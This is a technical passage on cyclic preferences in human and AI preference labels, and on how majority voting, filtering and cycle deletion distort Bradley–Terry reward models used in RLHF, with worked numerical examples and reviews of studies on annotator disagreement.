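If the two camps are equal in size, the test finds nothing, because their labels look like coin tosses. Labels from people with clear preferences can therefore pass the test, so a pass does not show that the disagreement is error.

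### Separating the ranking from the cycles

Cycle counts use only the winner of each comparison. A more precise method uses the strength of each preference and splits it into a part that scores can explain and a part that runs in circles. Mathematicians call this a Hodge decomposition. Okahara and colleagues apply it to the log-odds $M_{ij}$ that answer $i$ beats answer $j$:

$$M_{ij} = (s_i - s_j) + c_{ij}.$$

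The scores $s$ give the ranking part, and $c$ is the cyclic part. An answer's total gain from the cyclic part against some rivals equals its total loss against others. With three answers, the cyclic part is one third of the sum of the log-odds around the loop.

Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. The log-odds are 0.85 for A over B, 0.85 for B over C and −0.41 for C over A. They add up to 1.29, so the cyclic part contributes 0.43 to each step of the loop. Subtracting it leaves a ranking part of 0.42 for A over B, 0.42 for B over C and 0.84 for A over C. The ranking part alone would make A beat B about 60% of the time and C about 70% of the time, whereas the annotators preferred A to B 70% of the time and A to C 60% of the time. So about half of the preference for A over B, measured in log-odds, is cyclic, even though the majority preferences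 contain no cycle. With three equal groups, the ranking part is zero and the preferences are entirely cyclic.

Nine answers form 36 pairs. Describing the preferences across those pairs takes eight numbers for the ranking part and 28 for the cyclic part. Random variation in the labels will nearly always make some of those 28 differ from zero, so a developer needs to test whether the cyclic part is larger than chance would produce.

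If annotators have not compared every pair, the comparisons can also form loops that contain no complete triad. For example, they might have compared A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, but not A with C or B with D. A count of circular triads would miss an inconsistency in this loop, but the Hodge decomposition assigns it to a third component.

Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, provide such a test. It finds the scores that best fit the comparisons and then measures what they fail to explain:

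$$R = \sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\,\big(\bar{Y}_{ij} - (\hat\mu_i - \hat\mu_j)\big)^2.$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of times annotators compared answers $i$ and $j$, $\bar{Y}_{ij}$ is the average margin by which they preferred $i$, and $\hat\mu_i$ is the fitted score of answer $i$. The test simulates how large $R$ would be if the scores were right and only random error remained. If the actual value is much larger, the scores do not fit the comparisons. In simulations with a fixed number of items, this test was considerably better at detecting cycles than tests that use Kendall and Babington Smith's count. Singh and Davidov also applied it to National Basketball Association results and found persistent cycles among teams.

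The test needs loops. Without one, some set of scores fits the averages perfectly and $R$ is zero, whatever the annotators think.

Singh and Davidov developed the test mainly for graded comparisons, such as "A is much better than B", and discuss how to extend it to simple choices. If each annotator's grades are differences between her own scores for the answers, the average grades are differences between the average scores, and the cyclic part is zero. This is true even of the three equal groups, whose cycle appears only when each preference counts as one vote regardless of its strength. A clear cyclic part in average grades would therefore suggest that individual annotators compare answers in a way that scores cannot describe, or that they use the grading scale unevenly. It would be evidence against a Condorcet cycle.

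### Cycles in the judgements of language models

Researchers know more about cycles in AI judgements than in human ones because developers can ask an AI judge the same question as often as they like. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested two judges that are now several generations old. The judges compared answers from groups of three language models to instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard test set. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive for 4.0% to 8.5% of the instructions, and the rate was highest when the three models had similar ability. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were intransitive for 20.9% to 22.9%, whichever models it compared. Xu and colleagues suspect that it could not tell the answers apart and fell back on biases. This is consistent with its rate being close to the 25% expected if each preference were decided by a coin toss.

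One such bias is a preference for an answer because it comes first or second in the prompt, which makes repetition less useful for AI judges than for people. A judge that always favors the first position repeats its cycle whenever the answers stay in the same order, so the cycle is systematic but has nothing to do with the answers themselves. Xu and colleagues therefore presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results. When they also averaged over all instructions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, they found no cycles among the 20 models they compared.

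Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, carried out a more thorough test with seven open-weight models, the largest of which were Qwen 3.6 35B and Gemma 4 31B. The models had to choose between two items at a time in four tasks:

- deciding which of two jokes was funnier;
- deciding which of two people a runaway car should hit, in dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment;
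- deciding which of two US cities had more inhabitants;
- deciding which of two isotopes had the longer half-life.

Each task had 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs. Chawla and colleagues used four versions of the prompt, presented each pair in both orders, labeled the items with random letters, and repeated every comparison.

Their test relies on strong stochastic transitivity. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as in either of those comparisons. Any model that gives each item one score and adds independent, identically distributed noise to it meets this condition, including the Bradley–Terry model. The win rates of 70%, 70% and 60% above break the condition by ten percentage points.

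Chawla and colleagues ranked the items by Borda count, defined here as an item's average win rate against all the others. For every group of three items, they measured how far the top item's win rate over the bottom one fell short of the condition, and averaged these shortfalls. To find out how large a shortfall chance would produce, they fitted a curve that predicts one item's win rate over another from the difference in their Borda counts and never falls as that difference grows. They simulated 1,000 datasets from this curve. They used Borda counts to approximate the unknown scores, which they justify for scores that are fairly close together.

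The models violated the condition more than chance would explain on nearly every task. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The violations remained when Chawla and colleagues analysed each prompt version and presentation order separately, so mixing prompts or orders cannot explain them. The violations varied greatly in size. The typical average shortfall beyond chance was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. With so many comparisons, even a trivial violation can be statistically significant.

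The test rejects a single score with independent, identical noise, but it does not show what should replace it. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model switches between several consistent orderings, much as a group of people with different rankings would. In their mixture model, each comparison uses ordering $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. The language model then either tosses a coin, with probability $\alpha_k$, or chooses according to the Bradley–Terry scores $\theta_k$ of that ordering:

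$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_k \pi_k \left[ \frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk}) \right].$$

The analysis allowed up to five orderings and calculated their effective number, $\exp(-\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k)$, where $\pi_k$ is the share of choices that ordering $k$ accounts for. The effective number is 1 if a single ordering accounts for every choice and 2 if two orderings are equally common. On the Moral Machine dilemmas, it ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

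To check that the extra orderings were not just fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues left out all comparisons of one fifth of the pairs and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture model predicted these choices at least as well as single-score models did. It helped most on the Moral Machine and half-life tasks, and little or not at all on jokes and city populations.

A mixture of orderings does not explain every violation, though. The best fit for Gemma 4 31B on the Moral Machine dilemmas had only one ordering, and so did the best fit for OLMo 3 7B on half-lives. Yet both models exceeded the chance shortfall on these tasks, by 3.3 and 7.7 percentage points. Either these violations have another cause or the mixture model failed to find the other orderings.

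The transitivity test can also miss the presence of several orderings. Two groups with exactly opposite rankings satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, whatever their sizes, because every pair splits in the same proportion.

The study's factual tasks matter most for deciding whether to keep cyclic labels. Cities have only one correct order by population, but four of the seven models appeared to use two or more orderings. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its orderings and 41st in its most common one. Of the groups of three that included Denver, 13.8% violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 5.7% of all groups. Chawla and colleagues call such persistent mistakes about particular items "structured confusion". A systematic cycle may therefore be a systematic error, in which case rewarding a language model for agreeing with it would train the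 model to make the same error.

### Cycles in human votes

The largest public collection of human comparisons of language models comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. Votes combined across many prompts can show whether one score per model is enough to account for them, but not whether answers to a single prompt form a cycle, because each prompt gets only one comparison of two answers.

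Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the product rule on 1.8 million votes on 129 models from 2023 and 2024. The rule failed in a predictable way, with related models generally winning or losing against each other by more than their scores predicted. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against the same other opponents implied only 60.3%. The log-odds were 1.37 times as large as predicted for two versions of the same model, and 1.26 times as large for two sizes from the same generation. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed a difference in the same direction.

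A likely reason is that closely related models give similar answers, so voters judge them by the few details that differ. Unrelated models differ in many ways, so the choice depends more on taste. Differences among voters could produce the same pattern, and Bakshi and colleagues cannot tell the two explanations apart with Arena data.

This kind of failure can look like intransitivity even though nobody has a cyclic preference. Suppose an unrelated model is exactly as good as Llama 3 8B and beats it half the time. Llama 3 70B would beat the unrelated model about 60% of the time, but it would beat Llama 3 8B about 65% of the time. These win rates violate strong stochastic transitivity, but we would expect them if similar answers are easier to compare. The violations that Chawla and colleagues found could partly have the same cause, since their method cannot distinguish several orderings from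 noise that is correlated between items.

Bakshi and colleagues also tried models that can represent cycles, including one that gives each language model several numbers instead of one score. These predicted new votes almost no better than Bradley–Terry, and they did worse on pairs of language models that were not in the training data. Cycles among whole models therefore seem to play little part in human votes. This finding may not apply to reward models, which score individual answers. Cycles among answers to one prompt could cancel out when votes on thousands of prompts are combined, as they did for GPT-4-Turbo.

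People's moral choices provide better evidence of multiple orderings. Chawla and colleagues also fitted their mixture model to human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should hit. They found the equivalent of about 2.6 orderings. The most common, which accounted for 59% of the choices, ranked children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. Another 26% followed an ordering that ranked law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives, above children and pregnant women. The remaining 15% followed a third. A single ranking would hide the large minority with nearly opposite priorities.

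These orderings come from pooled choices, so they could represent different groups of people or the same people judging by different standards at different times. The dilemmas are also far more divisive than a typical comparison of two chatbot answers, so the number of orderings may be quite different for annotators of ordinary prompts.

### What data the tests need

Besides three or more answers per prompt and a closed loop of comparisons, the tests need repeated labels, and it matters who gives them:

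| Source of the cycle | Other annotators label the pairs | The same annotators label the same pairs again |
|---|---|---|
| Near-ties | Both directions equally common | Many labels change |
| Two equal, opposed camps | Both directions equally common | Labels stay the same |
| Three groups with a Condorcet cycle | One direction dominates | Labels stay the same |
| One cyclic rule that everyone shares | Same direction | Labels stay the same |
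| Standards that change from day to day | Depends on the standards in use | Labels change with the standard |

A developer needs repeat labels from both the original annotators and new ones, along with a record of who gave each label. Repeats from new annotators alone can't distinguish near-ties from opposed camps, and she can't tell a Condorcet cycle from opposed camps if only the original annotators repeat their labels. To detect changing standards, she also needs the date, the version of the instructions and the order in which the answers appeared.

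Annotator identities matter for a more fundamental reason. According to a result that Raheja and Pochhi cite in their survey, separate pairwise labels cannot reveal what types of annotators a population contains. Consider two populations:

- In one, half of the people rank the answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A.
- In the other, half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B.

In both populations, people split exactly 50–50 on every pair, but B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the people in the second. A developer cannot tell the two populations apart if each label comes from a different, anonymous person, no matter how many labels she collects.

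Raheja and Pochhi conclude that developers need rankings of three or more answers. Developers can get the same information by having one person label all three pairs from a set of three answers separately and recording that the labels belong together. This can also reveal a cycle in that person's own preferences, which a ranking cannot.

The mixture model of Chawla and colleagues seems to escape this limit, since it finds several orderings from pairwise choices alone. It does so by assuming that each ordering follows the Bradley–Terry model, apart from some choices made as if by coin toss, and by using 50 items, whose 1,225 win rates far outnumber the scores it must estimate. On artificial data that met these assumptions, it recovered up to four orderings well and was less accurate with five. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent check on whether the orderings they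 found in real choices exist. For human labels, a record of which annotator gave which label would provide such a check.

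## What majority voting and deletion do to the numbers

Repeated labels on the same answers carry three kinds of information:

- confidence, or how large a preference is, such as 60% of annotators against 90%;
- order, or which answer should get the higher score;
- cyclic structure, or whether preferences run in a circle and in which direction.

A reward model that gives each answer one score can represent confidence and order, but not cyclic structure. Small examples show how majority voting and deletion can change all three. The examples assume plenty of labels and, unless otherwise noted, a model that can set every score freely.

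### Majority voting widens score gaps

Suppose a dataset contains many pairs of one short and one long answer, and each annotator has a 60% chance of preferring the short one. A reward model trained on all the labels learns to score short answers 0.41 higher than long ones, because $\sigma(0.41)$ is 60%.

Now suppose the developer collects five labels on each pair and keeps only the majority's choice. The short answer wins if three, four or five annotators choose it. With $p = 0.6$, the probability of this is

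$$10\,p^3(1-p)^2 + 5\,p^4(1-p) + p^5 = 0.683.$$

Short answers now win 68.3% of the time in the remaining labels, so the model fits a gap of 0.77. The gap has nearly doubled, although nobody's preferences have changed. Flipping the minority's labels instead of discarding them gives the same result, since every 3–2 split then becomes 5–0.

| Annotators who prefer the short answer | Majority labels for it | Gap from all labels | Gap from majority labels |
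|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68.3% | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| 70% | 83.7% | 0.85 | 1.64 |
| 80% | 94.2% | 1.39 | 2.79 |
| 90% | 99.1% | 2.20 | 4.75 |

The next stage of training magnifies the difference. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the short answer by about 58, and a gap of 0.77 multiplies them by about 2,100. Four in ten annotators preferred the long answer, but if the starting model gave both answers equally often, the finished model would give the long one about once in 59 replies without majority voting and about once in 2,100 with it.

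Voting stretches all the gaps in the table by a similar factor, between 1.9 and 2.2, so the developer can undo most of the effect by raising the penalty from 0.1 to about 0.19. The stretching is strongest for large gaps, but there the finished model would nearly always give the preferred answer anyway. A developer who tries several penalties and compares the results might correct for the inflation without knowing about it.

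Retuning works less well if some pairs received three votes and others five. A 60% preference becomes a gap of 0.61 after three votes and 0.77 after five, and no single penalty corrects both. Retuning also doesn't help anyone who wants to use the scores directly, for example to find which answers people disagree about. Zhang and colleagues observed the inflation in reward models trained on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair. Where annotators agreed, the model trained on majority labels gave the answer it scored higher an average probability of 79%, compared with 67% for the model trained on all labels.

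Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, work out the general case for a simple model that classifies examples by a weighted sum of their features. If $m$ people label each example, majority voting inflates the fitted weights by a factor that grows like $\sqrt{m}$, so four times as many annotators roughly double the gaps. The relative sizes of the weights are still correct with enough data, but voting makes them harder to estimate. The variance of the weight vector's estimated direction falls like $1/m$ when all the labels are used, but only like $1/\sqrt{m}$ with majority labels. This is because close calls are the most informative examples, and voting makes the label nearly certain for all but the very closest, so only about one example in $\sqrt{m}$ still helps to determine the weights.

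These results assume that the logistic function correctly describes how annotators choose. If it doesn't, for instance because some annotators are more careful than others, the comparison reverses. The estimate from all labels then stops improving as the developer adds annotators, while the estimate from majority labels keeps improving. This is probably the best statistical argument for voting, since nobody knows the exact form of annotators' errors. However, Cheng and colleagues assume throughout that all annotators apply the same underlying weights and differ only in how noisily they do so, which rules out a minority that has different preferences.

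### Majority voting can change which answer comes first

With three or more answers, voting can also change their order. Suppose three annotators rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, and each of the five labels all three pairs:

| Pair | Labels | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 for A, 2 for B | A |
| A and C | 3 for A, 2 for C | A |
| B and C | 5 for B, 0 for C | B |

Across all 15 labels, B wins seven times, A six times and C twice, so a reward model trained on all of them ranks B first. If the developer first takes a majority vote on each pair, A beats both B and C, and the reward model ranks A first.

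The first result follows from a theorem in Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), *Distributional Preference Learning*. They prove that training on pooled labels ranks answers by Borda count, that is, by their total wins. The proof starts from a property of the Bradley–Terry model. Training stops when the pushes on each answer's score cancel. At that point, as *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* notes, the number of wins the model predicts for each answer equals the number it actually had:

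$$\sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i - r_j) = w_i.$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of times annotators compared answers $i$ and $j$, and $w_i$ is the total number of wins for answer $i$.

If annotators compare every pair equally often and B has more wins than A, the model must score B higher than A. If it scored A at least as high as B, it would predict that A does at least as well as B against C and wins at least half of its comparisons with B. It would then predict at least as many wins for A as for B, which contradicts the totals.

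In the example, the best fit scores B 0.31 above A and 1.55 above C. The model therefore predicts that 42% of annotators prefer A to B, although 60% do. This error occurs because the model has only one score for B, and B's five wins over C raise that score.

According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), voting first results in the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. A wins two, B one and C none. These labels agree perfectly with a ranking, so no finite scores fit them best. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) explains that an item that wins all its comparisons would get an infinite score. In practice, the gaps between scores keep growing until training ends or another limit stops them.

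When majority voting changes which of two answers scores higher, retuning the penalty cannot undo the change, because the penalty only determines how far training shifts the odds towards the higher-scoring answer. With pooled labels and $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of B over A by about 21. With majority labels, it raises the odds of A over B, whatever the penalty.

### Which of the two orders is better

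Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use the same pattern of preferences, with colours in place of answers, to argue against the Borda order. They think a language model should give A, because three of the five annotators rank it first and it beats each rival head to head. But the other two rank A last, while all five rank B first or second. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over depth of support. Its critics say it rewards bland answers.

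An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues with artificial data illustrates this. The options had stated values between 0 and 1. Those below 0.8 were worth their stated value to everyone, while those above 0.8 were worth twice their stated value half of the time and nothing the other half. The option at 1 was therefore the best on average. But its Borda count was only about 0.55, compared with 0.9 for an option just below 0.8, and the model's learned scores closely followed the Borda counts.

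Average benefit does not always favour pooling or always favour voting. Siththaranjan and colleagues also construct a case with three options:

- Option *a* is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest.
- Option *b* is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest.
- Option *c* is worth 2 to everyone.

On average, *a* is worth 6, *b* 2.8 and *c* 2. Majority voting would recover this better order here, because *a* beats each of the others 60% of the time and *b* beats *c* 90% of the time. A model trained on pooled labels puts *b* first, because *b* wins 65% of its comparisons and *a* only 60%.

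Majority voting would not help in another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, about a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. For the minority who need the grant, the information matters a great deal. With only two answers to compare, pooled labels and majority labels both favour leaving it out, and voting widens the gap. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always find the option with the highest average value, because two populations can produce identical labels even when one cares much more about an option than the other.

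A more practical objection to the Borda order is that it depends on which other answers the developer happened to include. If annotators had never seen C, A would have beaten B by three votes to two on pooled labels as well. Adding a second, slightly reworded version of C widens B's lead, with B winning 12 comparisons and A nine, not counting those between the two versions of C. Halpern and colleagues expect this to matter for language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer. Majority labels put A first however many versions of C there are.

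Siththaranjan and colleagues also conclude from the theorem that pooling gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three who like A best pretended to prefer C to B, A would come first with six comparisons won, ahead of C with five and B with four.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that standard training agrees with pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each pair. Pooling and voting are then the same operation, because each pair has only one vote. But that vote may come from someone with an unusual opinion. And since a reward model learns from similar pairs across many prompts, it may still average over people, as in the Borda theorem.

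Real reward models also cannot set every score freely, which weakens the case for both methods. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies reward models that are linear in a fixed set of features. It shows that the usual way of fitting individual preferences to such models can contradict majorities even when some linear reward would agree with all of them. It can also rank one answer below another that every annotator likes less. Fitting majority preferences solves the first problem, but no linear method that uses only majority preferences can solve the second. This is plausible because voting records the 5–0 result for B over C the same way as the 3–2 result for A over B. When a model has to get one of them wrong, the data no longer shows which error would be worse.

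### Dropping contested pairs

Suppose a developer drops every pair on which fewer than 80% of annotators agree. For the five annotators above, only B over C remains. Both comparisons involving A are gone, so the data no longer includes the answer that three annotators liked best. The reward model will still give A a score, but that score will be based on answers to other prompts, so A could rank first, last or in between.

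That may be acceptable if the contested pairs concern small matters where either answer would do, or if most of the disagreement comes from annotators who misread the prompt. But the developer should not expect the model to treat A and B as nearly equal, because the filter removed the 60–40 labels that would have trained it to do so.

A threshold also exaggerates the preferences in the pairs it keeps. In the earlier example of short and long answers, with five annotators per pair and a 60% preference for the short one, at least four annotators agree on about 42% of the pairs. They favour the short answer in 79% of those pairs, so if the developer keeps the majority label on them, the gap grows from 0.41 to 1.35. With a penalty of 0.1, this multiplies the odds of the short answer by about 760,000 instead of 58. The exaggeration is again fairly even. For preferences from just above 50% up to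 90%, gaps grow to between 3.3 and 3.5 times their true size. A larger penalty can therefore correct most of the exaggeration, but it cannot restore A's missing comparisons.

With so few votes, the filter also misses many contested pairs. If five annotators choose at random, at least four of them agree in 12 out of 32 cases. So when annotators overall are evenly divided on a pair, it still has a 37.5% chance of passing as a clear preference, in a random direction.

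### Deleting chance cycles

Another approach is to find groups of three answers whose labels form a cycle and delete all three labels. Suppose one ranking underlies the labels, with A one point above B and B one point above C. Deleting the cycles that arise by chance biases the remaining data, even though each cycle gives every answer one win and one loss.

The bias comes from the labels that contradict the ranking. When an annotator prefers C to A, the other two labels often follow the ranking, A over B and B over C, and this completes a cycle. Deletion therefore removes 53% of the labels for C over A, but only 7% of those for A over C. The surviving labels imply these gaps:

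| Pair | True gap | Gap implied by surviving labels |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1.18 |
| B and C | 1 | 1.18 |
| A and C | 2 | 2.69 |

The new gaps don't add up, because the two gaps between neighbouring answers are 1.18 each, which makes 2.36, while the gap between A and C is 2.69. The labels fitted the Bradley–Terry model before the developer cleaned them, but they no longer do. The best compromise is a gap of about 1.25 between neighbouring answers and 2.5 between A and C. This distortion is much smaller than the one five-vote majorities cause, and raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.125 would undo it almost exactly.

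Deletion can improve the fit if some labels are errors. For example, when the true gaps are 1, 1 and 2 and annotators answer one comparison in five by clicking at random, the uncleaned labels imply gaps of 0.78, 0.78 and 1.42. After the developer deletes the cyclic groups, the estimates are 0.92, 0.92 and 1.94, close to the true values.

So the same operation overshoots when annotators are careful but is about right when a fifth of their labels are worthless. To know which case applies, a developer needs to estimate the error rate, for example by having annotators label some pairs twice.

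### Deleting or outvoting a Condorcet cycle

Deletion instead shrinks the majorities in the case of the three equal groups who care about accuracy, clarity and brevity. Two-thirds of all annotators prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If a randomly chosen annotator labels each pair, most of the resulting cycles run in the majority's direction, so deleting them removes mostly labels that agree with the majority. In the sets of three labels that remain, A beats B 10 times in 18, so a real preference of 66.7% shrinks to 55.6%. The other two pairs shrink by the same amount.

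The fitted scores do not change, because the three answers remain tied. But someone who analyses the dataset later will conclude that people can hardly tell the answers apart, even though each annotator had clear preferences. If one annotator had labelled all three pairs in each group, her labels would have followed her own ranking, so there would have been no cycles to delete and the two-thirds majorities would have survived.

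Deleting only the label that closes the cycle does more damage. Suppose a developer breaks the cycle by discarding every label on the pair A and C. The remaining labels imply a gap of 0.69 between A and B and 0.69 between B and C, so the gap between A and C is 1.39. The model therefore predicts that 80% of annotators prefer A to C, but two thirds actually prefer C. With a penalty of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A over C by about a million. It would have left those odds unchanged if the developer had kept all the labels. Because the three majorities were equally large, the developer could just as well have discarded a different pair and put B or C first.

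The choice is less arbitrary if the majorities differ in size. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A to B, 65% prefer B to C and 55% prefer C to A. It seems natural to delete the comparison between C and A, which has the smallest majority, leaving the ranking A, B, C. A model trained on all the labels produces the same ranking, because A has the most wins and C the fewest, but it predicts that 58% of annotators prefer A to C. After the deletion it predicts 81%, even though only 45% do. With a penalty of 0.1, the odds of A over C rise by a factor of about 29 if all the labels are kept and about 2.3 million after the deletion.

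Majority voting does not remove a Condorcet cycle. If two-thirds of annotators share the majority preference on each of the three pairs, taking the majority of five votes per pair raises the share of labels that match that preference to 79%. The share of groups of three whose labels form a cycle rises from 33% to 50%, and it approaches 100% with very large panels. A developer who votes first to remove noise and then deletes the remaining cycles would delete the half of these groups in which the votes reflect the annotators' preferences most faithfully, mistaking them for errors.

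### What a single score can use

If the developer keeps cyclic labels, an ordinary reward model still cannot learn which way a cycle runs. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) explain in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that, given how often annotators compared each pair, the Bradley–Terry scores depend only on each answer's total number of wins. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, once each. Each answer has one win. If we reverse all three labels, each answer still has one win, so the fitted scores are the same.

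Cycles do affect what the reward model learns. Suppose there are 100 labels on each pair of three answers, from annotators whose preferences match reward gaps of 1 between neighbouring answers and 2 between the best and worst. Adding 50 cycles, each with one label on every pair, reduces the fitted gaps between neighbouring answers from 1 to about 0.59, whichever way the cycles run. The model still ranks the answers in the same order, but with less confidence.

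Whether the lower confidence is right depends on where the 50 cycles came from. If they came from annotators who had trouble choosing between the answers, the original 100 labels overstated the preferences, and the smaller gaps are more accurate. The smaller gaps are also more accurate if the cycles reflect groups of annotators with different priorities, since the population is then more divided than the original labels suggested. But if the labels came from people who clicked without reading, the smaller gaps are wrong and the developer should remove those labels.

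When a cycle is perfectly balanced and there are no other labels, all the scores are equal, so training should leave the odds between the answers as they were in the starting model. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that this is unlikely in practice, because random variation during training will give one answer a slightly higher score. With a penalty of 0.1, an accidental gap of 0.3 multiplies that answer's odds by 20. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* describes the extreme case, in which the penalty approaches zero and a fully trained language model tends to give only one answer, even if no answer beats all the others. Maura-Rivero and colleagues would prefer the model to give all three answers equally often.

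An ordinary reward model cannot represent a cycle, so deleting a balanced one therefore removes no cyclic structure from what the model learns. It does remove labels that would have made the model less confident, and deleting only part of the cycle may also leave the model with the wrong order. Some other models score pairs of answers instead of single answers and can represent a cycle. These models can use the cycle's direction, but a developer can no longer supply it after deleting the labels from the dataset itself and not just from one training run.

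## Why annotators disagree about model outputs

Two studies look at why people's labels conflict. Zhang and colleagues examined pairs of answers on which different people disagreed. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined people who contradicted themselves, in *Position*, a paper arguing that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences. Neither group counted cycles, and the second used ratings of single items instead of comparisons, so any conclusion about cyclic labels has to be inferred from their findings.

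### How often people disagree

Zhang and colleagues used two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four annotators per pair. Each annotator said which answer was better and whether the difference was slight or significant, or called a tie. The unfiltered version of HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators per pair. These annotators scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, so Zhang and colleagues subtracted one score from the other and treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

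A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had a significant preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, and 11% of all pairs had significant preferences on both sides. In HelpSteer2, the figures were 24% and 15%.

The first two percentages alone don't show that people have different tastes. If four annotators all preferred the same answer in each pair but each independently picked the wrong one 12% of the time, at least one would dissent on 40% of pairs. Near-ties are a less convincing explanation for the pairs where annotators significantly preferred opposite answers, since an annotator who can hardly tell two answers apart has no reason to call one significantly better.

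Agreement was low in both datasets. Cohen's κ, which is 0 when annotators agree only as often as they would by chance, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 team's own figure, 0.706, was higher partly because the team had already filtered the annotations for agreement.

### What they disagree about

Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they would assign the same causes.

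| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
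| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a disagreement can have several causes. The refusal rows also seem to overlap, since two give the reason for refusing and two describe the comparison. Refusals are more common in MultiPref, probably because some of its prompts come from an Anthropic dataset about harmful requests.

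Many of the disagreements are easy to understand. One user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers are 356 and 53 words long. Another asks the model to act as a database server, writing "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One answer describes the server's qualities, and the other prints a command prompt and waits for input. It isn't clear which kind of answer each user wanted, so two careful annotators could choose differently.

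Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. Their evidence only partly supports this. The coders agreed moderately well, with a κ of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Even if each percentage in the table is based on 100 pairs, the 38% for length has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

A bigger problem is that the coders inferred the causes from the answers, without asking the annotators. If one answer is much longer than the other, a coder can reasonably attribute the disagreement to length, even if the dissenting annotator misread the prompt or clicked without looking. Pairs on which everyone agrees also differ in length and format, so it would help to know how often coders would find the same "causes" in those pairs.

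The last row of the table covers mistakes in the answers, such as false statements, that one annotator notices and another misses or considers unimportant. Majority voting can get these cases wrong, because the outvoted annotator may be the only one who noticed the false statement. The list has no category for careless annotators.

### Contested pairs in a trained reward model

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on both datasets, once on the majority labels and once on all labels. Each model started from the language model Llama 3 8B. They tested each one on 500 new pairs and measured accuracy as how often the answer the model scored higher matched an individual annotator's choice. Accuracy can't get close to 100%, because the model can match only one side when annotators split 3–1.

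They also tested whether the models could flag contested pairs by giving the two answers similar scores. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller score gap than a randomly chosen uncontested one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Dataset | Training labels | Accuracy | AUROC for contested pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Majority | 66.3% | 0.458 |
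| MultiPref | All | 64.8% | 0.438 |
| HelpSteer2 | Majority | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| HelpSteer2 | All | 67.8% | 0.489 |

The differences in accuracy are small enough that they could be due to chance with 500 test pairs. None of the four models could find contested pairs.

An even split among annotators should pull the scores of two answers together, but a reward model trained on all labels also learns from other prompts. If annotators generally preferred detailed answers, the model may confidently score a detailed answer higher even for a prompt where people are divided.

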